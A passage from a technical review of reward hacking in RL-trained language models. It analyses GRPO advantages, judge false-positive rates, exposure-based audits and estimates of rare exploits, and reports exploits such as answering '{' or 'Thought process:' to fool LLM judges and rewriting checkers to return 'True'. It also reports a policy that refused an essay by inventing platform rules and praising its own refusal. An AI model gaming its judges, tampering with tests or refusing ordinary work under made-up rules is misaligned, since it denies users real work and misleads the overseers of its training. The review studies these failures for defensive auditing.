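The 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when the judge accepts k of G responses, the GRPO update for that problem equals √(k(G−k))/G times the difference between two averages. The first is the average direction that makes the accepted responses more likely, and the second is the same average for the rejected ones. With G = 8, the multiplier is 0.33 for one accepted response and 0.43 for six, so the updates are of similar size. But an exploit supplies the whole accepted average when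 it is the only accepted response, and a sixth of it when it is one of six.

A pattern also loses ground whenever the judge rejects it. Averaging over both outcomes, and leaving out the constant √(7/8), the expected advantage of one sampled response with the pattern is

FPR · √((1−q)/q) − (1−FPR) · √(q/(1−q)) = (FPR − q) / √(q(1−q))

The sign depends on whether the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the average response. With acceptance rates of 21% for hard problems and 64% for easy ones, the results are:

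| Judge accepts the pattern | Expected advantage, hard problems | Expected advantage, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1.69 | 0.54 |
| 61% of the time | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| 30% of the time | 0.22 | −0.71 |

The authority claim, which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepts 61% of the time, has a positive expected advantage on hard problems and a slightly negative one on easy problems. Lyu and colleagues multiplied expected advantage by propensity to get a second score, which also ranked all 12 winners first. This score reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the core runs, mostly because it is low for the high-exposure patterns that policies ignored on easy problems. To compute it, an audit that already measures exposure needs only to add the judge's acceptance rate on the starting policy's ordinary responses.

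*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reaches a related theoretical result for training without group normalisation. It models training as smooth ascent on the verifier's acceptance rate and shows that accepted wrong answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers. A pattern that starts at 3% of responses with an FPR of 60% makes up about 8% of accepted responses if accepted honest attempts are 20% of all responses, but under 3% if they are 64%. The pull towards the pattern grows with its share, though the model also contains a second term that can oppose it.

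Training may reinforce exploits most strongly on the hardest problems. A group whose rewards are all identical produces no update. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often this happened in groups of eight, and found that the problems it classes as unlearnable contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. Honest learning on unlearnable problems is therefore slow, but if the judge accepts one exploit and the other seven responses fail, the update favours only the exploit. If all eight responses to an easy problem pass, an accepted exploit among them isn't reinforced. Lyu and colleagues left out problems that their policy never solved in eight attempts, so their hard pool excludes the cases where this effect should be strongest.

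Removing the division by the standard deviation, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does, would shrink the gap but not close it. An accepted response would then have an advantage of 0.77 to 0.81 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones. The comparison is also confounded, because the two pools drew on two collections of problems in different proportions. The gap in advantages persists within one collection, but Lyu and colleagues did not train on pools from a single source.

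### Takeovers and patches

Exposure predicts only which pattern comes first, not whether it lasts. In three of the four low-share runs where the other seeded pattern had the higher FPR, that pattern reached onset 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Its exposure before training was 0.89 to 1.46, lower than that of any pattern that came first.

The expected-advantage formula explains these takeovers. Early in a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the judge accepts about 21% of responses, so the authority claim and the empty explanation both have positive expected advantages, and the one the policy writes more often grows faster. Once the authority claim fills most of each group, the group's acceptance rate approaches 61% and the claim's expected advantage falls toward zero. The empty explanation, with an FPR of 90%, still has an expected advantage of 0.59, so it overtakes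 the authority claim if the policy still produces it. In one of these runs, the empty explanation had disappeared from the outputs, and the authority claim remained dominant until the end.

In six runs across all the experiments, the policy began exploiting another pattern later, and in every one that pattern had a higher FPR than the winner. So propensity had the most influence on the start of exploitation, while where it went next depended most on the size of the judge's flaw. The earlier example of the summary and the odd phrase followed the same order.

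Lyu and colleagues also simulated a patch. They recorded which pattern should come first, then repeated four of the core runs with one pattern rejected by rule. The remaining pattern with the highest exposure came first in three of the four runs, at steps 60, 80 and 50, compared with predictions of 55, 61 and 66. The highest-FPR pattern came first in none of the runs.

In two of the four runs, the patch blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the patch blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and another pattern reached onset only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. A developer who fixes the exploit that has just appeared may therefore gain very little time.

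The fourth prediction was wrong. Exposure was highest for the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time, but the judge was already accepting 26% of ordinary responses, so the notice had almost no advantage and stayed rare. The first exploit was instead the authority claim, which ranked third by exposure. The expected-advantage score would also have been wrong, because it favoured the empty explanation, which had an exposure of 2.15 compared with 2.04 for the authority claim.

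### The accurate judge that the policy exploited

These experiments make an earlier observation by Huang and colleagues easier to interpret. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker and sent every answer it rejected to a model judge. With the off-the-shelf judge DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the training reward stayed close to what GPT-4o would have given. They then fine-tuned that judge on about 20,000 examples, which raised its recall on difficult cases from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. With the improved judge, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's after about 450 steps, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed.

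Most of the exploits were either a single symbol such as "{" or long runs of random characters. In one example, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy answered "{". The judge read this as the set {0.3}, reasoned that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number, and accepted the answer.

Huang and colleagues' static probes had not clearly separated the two judges. The original judge accepted 12.3% of probes on average and the fine-tuned one 18.8%. For empty symbols, the rates were 23.6% and 29.5%. They suggested that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original judge. But the same starting policy exploited the fine-tuned judge, so the policy's strength can't be the whole explanation.

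Lyu and colleagues found a much larger difference between the judges when they tested single strings. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, whereas the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Averaging "{" with the other symbols had hidden most of the gap. They then trained the same seeded policies against both judges. On the hard pool, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge under all three seeds and the original under one, the only seed where the original judge's top exposure passed 1.92. The fine-tuned judge was also more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933).

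The acceptance rate probably mattered in the original runs too. When Huang and colleagues trained on the same problems with a third judge, xVerify-3B-Ia, the average reward ranged from 0.43 to 0.56. If rewards were similar with the other two judges, writing "{" would have lowered a policy's average reward with the original judge and raised it with the fine-tuned one.

The random characters fit this prediction less well. In the probes, the fine-tuned judge accepted 10.6% of random strings, about half the original judge's rate. The judge may have accepted the strings that the policy converged on much more often than freshly generated ones, but Huang and colleagues did not measure this.

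The policy showed no exploitation in the run with xVerify-3B-Ia. This judge outputs a verdict without written reasoning and accepted only 0.4% of the probes. Its training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's through step 550. Lyu and colleagues also found no exploitation of a smaller version of the judge in any of their runs. When a judge accepts almost none of the patterns, exposure is close to zero however often the policy writes them.

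### Policies that nobody seeded

None of the unseeded runs by Lyu and colleagues showed exploitation. Even if a judge accepted all 19 responses that contained a pattern, out of 174,760, the starting exposure would be about 0.03, which is about 70 times lower than for any first exploit in the main runs. Extrapolating the timing fit that far gives an onset around step 11,000. The experiments therefore show that exposure predicts the first exploit once a policy already writes the patterns a few percent of the time, but not that it would predict which exploit emerges in a policy that rarely or never writes them at the start.

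Much of the predictive accuracy came from the seeding itself. Using the assigned dose instead of the measured propensity gave an AUROC of 0.971, and all 12 winners still ranked first.

The test of dose alone just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the core runs, patterns reached onset in none of 112 combinations of run and pattern at a dose of 0.3%, two of 112 at 1.2% and seven of 112 at 4.0%. Because all nine onsets came from four families, the lowest p-value the design could have produced was 0.017. Other evidence supports an effect of dose. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, 5%, 10% or 20% of which contained tampering, and in all three, tampering began later at 5% than at the higher shares.

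Exploitation can still emerge without seeding, as it did for Huang and colleagues. They sampled 8,192 responses per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues, for a total of about 3.7 million by step 450. If their policy wrote the patterns as rarely as the smaller policy of Lyu and colleagues did, it would have written them about 400 times by then. At the same rate, a full run by Lyu and colleagues would contain about eight.

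Larger batches give rare patterns more chances to appear, but they may not speed up exploitation proportionally. An update usually averages over the batch, so 32 times as many responses at the same propensity make the push towards a pattern steadier but not 32 times as strong. All the main runs used 256 responses per step, so we can't tell from them whether onset depends on the number of rewarded responses or on their share of the batch. Until someone varies the batch size, the threshold of 1.92 applies only to runs of that size.

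The audit also has to grow with the run. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. At 256 responses per step, its exposure is then at most 0.19, which is safely low. At 8,192 responses per step, the same bound on propensity allows up to six rewarded responses per step.

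## Ways to measure how easily a policy produces a feature

An auditor who finds no example of a pattern in 4,000 responses doesn't know whether it occurs once in 10,000 responses or once in a billion. In a run of 76,800 responses, the policy would produce the pattern about eight times at the first rate and almost certainly never at the second. Distinguishing these rates by counting requires a much larger sample, so researchers have also tried prompting the policy to produce the feature and estimating its probability indirectly.

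### Counting

Counting measures propensity directly, but it requires a detector, and some features are much easier to detect than others. Lyu and colleagues wrote rules for their 14 families of exploits that matched all 6,123 labelled examples of judge-fooling answers and flagged none of 12,500 correct solutions, partly because the exploits replaced the whole answer. Wang and colleagues studied a feature that was harder to detect because it amounted to a fixed three-part structure. Their rules had to ignore plain lists of three items, which many tasks call for anyway.

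An auditor can compute the probability of one exact string from its tokens, without sampling. When Lyu and colleagues measured propensity as a probability, exposure still predicted exploitation better than the judge's false-positive rate alone, by about the same margin as with counts. But most features can be expressed by many different strings. For example, the probability of one confident sentence is a poor estimate of the total probability that the policy sounds confident.

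A count also applies only to the prompts the auditor used. The same policy may often write a phrase when answering medical questions but hardly ever when responding to other requests.

### Asking the policy for the feature

Wang and colleagues ran their experiment with added bonuses in an environment called CHERRL, which uses two Qwen3.5-27B judges to keep the bias separate from the measure of quality. One judge scored each response against the task's rubric. The other checked for a chosen feature, and the reward rose by 0.5 if it found that feature. The four features were particular words (lexical), blessing phrases (tone), explicit self-praise and a rigid structure (format). Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, and rewarded one feature in each run.

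The researchers counted exploitation as having started once the average bonus per response reached one threshold and the feature's share of responses with near-perfect scores reached another. They tried twelve combinations, with bonus thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12 and share thresholds from 15% to 30%, and used the onset step that occurred most often. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight settings.

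| Dataset | Feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Produced when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 100% |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 66% |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 95% |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | – | 98.67% |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 98.67% |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 100% |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 95% |
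| HealthBench | Format | none | – | 66% |

The last column shows the policy's ability to produce each feature when asked, measured with 300 direct requests per feature. Ability is almost useless for predicting onset. The policy could praise itself 95% of the time, yet self-praise was the last exploit to appear on both datasets. The policy never exploited blessings on VerInstruct, but they were the first exploit to appear on HealthBench. Ability has one value per feature, so it can't explain an outcome that changes with the dataset.

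Wang and colleagues use the policy's ability to produce a feature to explain how fast an exploit spreads once it has started. In five of the six runs, the feature's share rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was format, which was the hardest feature for the policy to produce. They then repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. On VerInstruct, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses at every bonus size. On HealthBench, the lexical feature went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

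Ability may well limit the spread of a rigid format, but the bonus may not explain all of that spread. The format passed 20% of responses at steps 171, 171 and 169, so tripling the bonus made almost no difference there either. A larger bonus did help the lexical feature, which passed 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80. If the bonus had no effect on the format at any size, some of the rise may have come from the task itself, because a clear structure often improves answers to instruction-following prompts. Tracking the format in a run without any bonus would test this.

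Wang and colleagues propose that the timing of onset depends instead on how closely the feature is associated with doing the task well. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation began. The ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in successful responses (rubric score above 0.5) by the odds of finding it in the others, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses. Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio was associated with an earlier onset.

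The effective bonus, which accounts for the rest of the response, predicts this pattern. If responses with self-praise also do the task worse, their lower rubric scores offset part of the 0.5 bonus, so training rewards self-praise less. Self-praise also did the most damage once the policy learned it. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy trained on VerInstruct scored 33.3 with no bonus and 23.7 with the self-praise bonus.

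The evidence for the odds ratio is thin, though. Wang and colleagues report that the relationship held at all three bonus sizes, but their figures contradict this. At a bonus of 0.3, VerInstruct format had a higher odds ratio than HealthBench lexical (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). The same happened at a bonus of 1.0, with odds ratios of 0.95 and 0.87 and onsets at steps 262 and 70. The two settings come from different datasets, which may explain the mismatch, but if so, the odds ratio doesn't carry over from one task to another.

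They also came up with both explanations after seeing the onsets, and six onsets can do little to distinguish between explanations. Starting frequency could account for the order just as well. The lexical feature on HealthBench was a set of closing phrases such as "feel free to ask". A chat model probably ends many medical answers this way without being rewarded for it, but would seldom praise its own reply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy didn't exploit the format on HealthBench because it was rare, as with the blessings on VerInstruct. Counting each feature in the starting policy's responses would have tested this directly and taken little compute compared with a training run.

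In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, using a test program with three known loopholes to provide the reward. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed the proper ones. They asked it whether each solution solved the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and what made that possible. Two other language models graded the answers.

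The share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions well passed 35% at about step 124. Sustained cheating, defined as cheating in a quarter of the model's own solutions, began at about step 164. The answers also helped predict later cheating when the current rate was low. Among checkpoints where under 5% of solutions were cheats, those with high scores on the questions cheated 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

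This is a better predictor than ability was in CHERRL, but it is available only once training has begun, and only for loopholes the auditor already knows about. It also suits exploits that take some understanding, such as overriding the comparison that a test relies on. It is less suited to exploits like answering "Thought process:", which a policy can start doing without understanding why the judge accepts it.

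### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a different distribution in which the event is common, then correcting for the difference. Let p(y) be the policy's probability of opening its response with the text y, q(y) a second model's probability of the same opening, and E a variable equal to 1 if the finished response contains the exploit and 0 if it doesn't. The second model writes the opening and the policy finishes the response. Then

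probability of the exploit = average over openings from q of [ p(y)/q(y) · E ]

Suppose the policy begins one in a million responses with a certain sentence, and half of those responses contain the exploit. The exploit then appears by this route about once in two million responses, so an auditor would have to sample about that many from the policy to see it. Now suppose a second model writes the same sentence 20% of the time, so that one in ten of its responses contains the exploit. Each of those is weighted by the ratio of the two models' probabilities of writing the sentence, 0.000001/0.2 = 0.000005. Averaged over all the second model's responses, this gives 0.0000005, the exploit's true probability by this route under the policy, and a few dozen responses are enough to estimate it.

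The method underestimates how often the policy produces the exploit when the policy has another route to it that the second model rarely takes. If the policy also reaches the exploit through a different opening, which it writes once in 10,000 responses, and the second model almost never writes that opening, the sample will contain no examples of this more common route. The estimate will then be about 100 times too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

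*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model outputs a particular rare token, sampling more heavily from the inputs most likely to produce it. An exploit is usually a whole response rather than a single token, so it is harder to construct a good distribution to sample from. The research group EleutherAI tried to do this for programming exploits.

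EleutherAI generated problems whose checking programs each had one deliberate flaw, with a hint about the flaw in the prompt. It then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on solutions that exploit such flaws, and saved checkpoints along the way. To get natural-looking openings for the model's responses, it fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploiting solutions without reasoning. When the copy was then allowed to reason before answering, about 34% of its attempts still ended in an exploit. EleutherAI used the first few words of the copy's reasoning as openings for the model under study. For comparison, it also sampled 64 ordinary responses per problem at the early checkpoints and counted the exploits.

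| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Counted exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They became roughly right only when exploits were common enough to count easily, and some later estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. Each early estimate depended on a few successful exploits with very uneven weights, so the estimates varied widely.

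The early exploits explain most of the error. EleutherAI searched the reasoning that preceded exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such word, compared with only 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. Most of the model's first exploits came from innocent reasoning that happened to end in code the flawed checker accepted. The openings taken from the copy talked about exploiting from the start, so they missed the way most early exploits arose. An auditor who looks only for signs of intent would miss these exploits too.

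The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI fitted a slope to the first few checkpoints for each type of exploit and tested whether it predicted which types would later pass a 10% exploit rate. With checkpoints up to about step 14, the slope separated the two groups completely (AUROC 1.00). The AUROC was 0.82 with openings from a copy of an unrelated model and 0.52, close to guessing, with openings written by Claude. The probability of a few example exploits, computed as one would for a string such as "{", gave 0.45.

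The test was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges. It covered 16 cases, and 8 of the 10 negative ones came from a control model that had never trained on exploits. Separating a model that learns exploits from one that doesn't is much easier than predicting which exploit a single model will learn. Plain counting also showed a clear trend, with the counted rate growing tenfold between checkpoints 1 and 6.

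The method would be most useful for exploits too rare to count. Four of the harder types didn't appear in any of the about 4,000 ordinary responses at each checkpoint before checkpoint 25. At checkpoint 25, the estimated rate for those types was 0.00081 and the counted rate was 0.00099, which is encouraging, but there are no nonzero counts to check the earlier estimates against.

EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, in which every step raises the probability of exploits whether or not the model would have written them on its own. A rising estimate is therefore weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than the AUROC suggests.

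### When the exploit is already common

None of these measures helps much if the policy already produces the exploit all the time. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The judges were given the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and the reward was the judge's calibrated probability that the answer was correct. He tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, which he calls cells, using two Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

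For each cell he set a threshold that 80% of the policy's correct answers passed before training, and he recorded the share of wrong answers that also passed it. His measure of depth is how far this share moved from its starting value towards 100%, averaged over steps 101 to 150. The judge's quality at the start is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the results were:

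| Judge | AUROC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Depth | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (0.33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 0.11 |
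| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.09 |

Over all 12 cells, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUROC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The policy's average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any cell. But the larger policy improved by 0.054 when Wang rewarded it for answers that were actually correct.

The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary attempts with a mistake. In one, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5-7B scored this answer 0.82. A language-model agent classified the first error in 220 such answers and found that 127 used the wrong method, 54 made an arithmetic error and 28 misread a quantity.

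Reachability doesn't matter here because both policies already produce rewarded mistakes early in training. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, about 76% of the small policy's early answers were wrong, and the judge accepted 27% of the wrong answers. About one response in five was therefore a rewarded mistake, or 13 of the 64 responses in each step. If that share were the same on every problem, the policy could produce only such mistakes with a KL divergence of −ln 0.2, or 1.6 nats, from its early distribution. For the larger policy with Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are 7 responses per step and 2.2 nats. Any policy that makes mistakes can produce these exploits, so how far training exploits the judge depends on how many of the mistakes the judge accepts.

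Wang also measured the divergence at onset, which he defined here as a depth of 0.3. It was 5.0 to 7.3 nats per response for the small policy with Qwen2.5-3B and 13.5 to 15.8 nats for the larger policy with Qwen2.5-7B, though the second range comes from only two of the four runs. Both ranges are several times the divergence that the exploit requires.

Much of the rest probably came from the policies concentrating on the answers they already thought most likely. By step 50, accuracy on randomly sampled answers had risen by 13 and 23 percentage points for the two policies trained with Qwen2.5-3B, while accuracy on their single most likely answers had hardly changed.

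In the earlier example of the odd phrase and the summary, the larger bias overtook the smaller one at about 13 nats, and real runs without a KL penalty can move that far within about 60 steps. But that figure assumes that training distributes its divergence optimally across all possible responses, including ones the policy has never written. Wang's policies diverged by a similar amount by changing things they already did, and he saw no odd strings among the answers he read that had fooled the judge.

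The study also helps explain why policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, whereas the better judges held up best in Wang's runs. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is informative when the exploits are ordinary wrong answers, as in Wang's runs, but not when they are strings like "{" or "Thought process:", which the test answers almost never contain.

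Wang set out to test a rival account, in which the speed of exploitation depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. In two comparisons he fixed in advance, the cell with the larger gap reached onset sooner, which contradicts that account. With only two policies and 12 cells, though, his data can't formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge alone.

He then looked for a better predictor than AUROC by screening eight candidates on the first eight cells. He chose a calibration slope, which measures how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's raw score. Its rank correlation with depth in those cells was 0.95, against 0.76 for AUROC. He fixed this choice and tested it on three new judges, looking at the results only after all the runs were done. The slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUROC ordered all three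 correctly. Random guessing would order three judges perfectly one time in six, so the test is inconclusive, though it shows that a predictor picked from eight candidates can easily look better than it is.

AUROC also fails in some cases. The judges Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B had nearly equal AUROCs for the larger policy, 0.702 and 0.697, but ended at depths of 0.98 and 0.80.

### A worked audit

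A useful audit considers both the judge's errors and the features the policy tends to produce. Its sample size depends on the rarest feature the auditor needs to detect. A feature with frequency p is absent from all n responses with probability (1−p)^n, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. Estimating the frequency takes more responses. Even after the feature has appeared 100 times, the 95% interval extends about 20% of the estimate on either side.

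| Frequency of the feature | Responses for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Responses for about 100 sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

Suppose a team plans to train with 256 responses per step and an exposure threshold of 1.92, as Lyu and colleagues did. A feature that the judge always accepts reaches that threshold at a frequency of 0.75%. A tenfold margin lowers the limit to 0.075%. Testing for a feature at that limit takes 4,000 responses, as many as Lyu and colleagues used and about 5% of the responses in one of their runs. If their timing formula holds at that frequency, a feature just below the limit would reach onset at about step 1,500, or nearer step 1,000 if it spread as fast as the patterns in their low-share runs.

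The team also tests each suspect feature on 471 wrong answers to find how often the judge accepts them. The judge accepts 25% of the policy's ordinary responses. The figures below are invented.

| Feature of a wrong answer | Found in 4,000 responses | Judge accepts | Exposure per step | Expected advantage of one response | Expected advantage per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have checked the result | 160 | 30% | 3.1 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
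| Cites a theorem instead of showing work | 60 | 60% | 2.3 | 0.81 | 3.1 |
| Consists of "{" | 0 | 85% | under 0.17 | 1.39 | under 0.27 |

Ranking the features by the judge's false-positive rate alone puts "{" first, ranking by exposure puts the claim of checking first, and ranking by expected advantage puts the theorem first. The judge accepts the claim of checking barely more often than it accepts ordinary responses, so the claim may well stay rare, as the fake system notice did in the patched run by Lyu and colleagues. The policy is therefore more likely to exploit the theorem first.

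With 471 tests, sampling error means the 30% could be anywhere from 26% to 34%, so the claim's edge over ordinary responses could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. Expected advantage also gave the wrong prediction of which feature would win in that patched run. Because the comparison is this close, correcting the judge on both features before training is more sensible than correcting only one.

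Testing the judge can sometimes be enough to decide whether to train against it. Lyu and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, as a judge and found that it accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of their other strings. Even at 4.4%, the highest frequency their seeded policies had reached, the exposure would have been under 0.17, so they didn't train against this judge.

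That result covers only strings on the auditors' list. To find exploits that nobody listed, the team can have the judge score the 4,000 sampled responses and compare its verdicts with a reliable check of the answers. If 3,300 are wrong and the judge accepts 10% of those, people can read all 330 accepted mistakes. The acceptance rate is also a warning sign. In Wang's runs, judges that began by accepting 16% to 22% of wrong answers accepted about half of them after 100 steps, and judges that began at 27% or more accepted at least three quarters.

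Lyu and colleagues had a rule-based checker for this comparison, and Wang had the GSM8K answers. For essays or medical advice, the check would need expert readers or a much stronger judge, and would be too expensive to run on more than a small part of the sample.

Once training starts, the team can also measure feature frequencies in the policy's training responses, without extra sampling. If each step generates 256 responses, a feature with a frequency of 0.1% has a 95% chance of appearing within 12 steps. By rerunning its detectors on recent responses, the team can see a feature becoming more common long before it dominates.

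## How training changes what the policy can reach

An audit before training measures only the starting policy, which begins to change with the first update. If training can make a rare feature common, how often the starting policy produces that feature is a poor guide to how often the policy will produce it 500 steps later. The takeovers in the low-share runs by Lyu and colleagues already show this problem on a small scale.

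### Reaching a rare exploit one part at a time

Suppose an exploit has four parts, and the starting policy adds each part to 1% of the responses that already have the earlier ones. The complete exploit then appears in one response in 100 million. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps with 1,000 responses each has about a 1% chance of producing it once.

But if each part raises the score by itself, training can add the parts one at a time. The first part appears in about ten responses per step. Once nearly every response has it, the second appears in about ten per step, and so on. The final divergence from the starting policy is 4 × 4.6 = 18.4 nats either way, because the logarithms add up. However, sampling the complete exploit from the starting policy takes 100 million responses on average, while sampling the four parts in turn takes about 400, plus the training needed to make each part common.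 The wait is therefore the exponential of the KL divergence only when the exploit has to appear all at once.

This works only if each part improves the score on its own. If two parts help only in combination, the policy has to sample both in the same response. When each appears in 1% of responses, that happens about once every ten steps.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe an exploit that seems to have come from such a process. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, some of which reasoned in writing before scoring while others gave a score directly. They then trained three policies against the judges for up to 1,200 GRPO steps.

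Policies trained with judges that scored directly earned rising scores from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

Liu and colleagues then found that a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the smaller of these two reasoning judges had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for a 350-word essay about habits, it refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It added a line suggesting that the response had ended, praised its own refusal, and wrote out invented rules that banned exactly what the user had asked for. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. The scoring prompt included an instruction to rate any output crafted to win a high score as very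 poor, but gpt-oss-120b gave the essay refusal a 9. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a different judge, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Llama-3.1-8B presumably refuses some requests without any training, but it must rarely invent a matching rule for each refusal. Liu and colleagues did not measure how rarely. Learning these two parts in sequence would produce a slow start followed by a fast rise, but a single lucky discovery would look much the same. Earlier checkpoints could distinguish these explanations, because if the policy learned the parts in sequence, plain refusals should have become common before invented rules did.

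The same model developed a different exploit against a judge that compared pairs of answers. It added requirements to the user's instruction that its own answer already met, so the rival answer appeared to fall short. The behavior this policy learned therefore depended on which changes the judge rewarded during training as well as on where the policy started.

### Whether a KL penalty keeps exploits out of reach

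A KL penalty should keep a policy near its starting point. Liu and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored responses without reasoning first. They set the penalty's weight, β, to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the policy exploited the judge in a similar way at every value. They did not repeat the test with reasoning judges, and the invented-policy strategy arose in training without any penalty.

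The formula for the best policy suggests why these penalties failed. A response one standard deviation above its group's average has an advantage of 1 in GRPO, so even at β = 0.1 the optimum would multiply its relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes fixed rewards and GRPO's advantages change as the policy does. Still, it suggests that the strongest penalty tested would block only exploits that were very rare or barely better than ordinary answers. A KL penalty of ordinary strength is therefore poor protection, but its failure here is compatible with the idea that rarer exploits take more nats of KL divergence to reach.

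### Exploits that earlier training leaves behind

A policy may also start reinforcement learning with an exploit it learned from its fine-tuning data. In Countdown-Code, the environment where a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with its checker, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it sometimes cheated without being told to, for example by rewriting the check to always return "True". The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the tests, so these cheats entered the fine-tuning set. This filter uses the same flawed signal as the later reinforcement learning, so it admits the exploits that training will later reward.

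After fine-tuning, the models still cheated at a rate close to zero, but the ones that learned to cheat did so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A rate that looks like zero on a chart can be high enough for this to happen. If a policy reproduced the 1.2% share of cheats in its data, it would write about three cheats in each step of 256 responses. The tests would accept all of them, so the exposure would be above the 1.92 threshold from the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

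The best evidence that the data caused the cheating comes from a run in which Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other countermeasure they tried. When the cheating solutions were left in, the model tampered in 96% of its most likely answers by the end of training.

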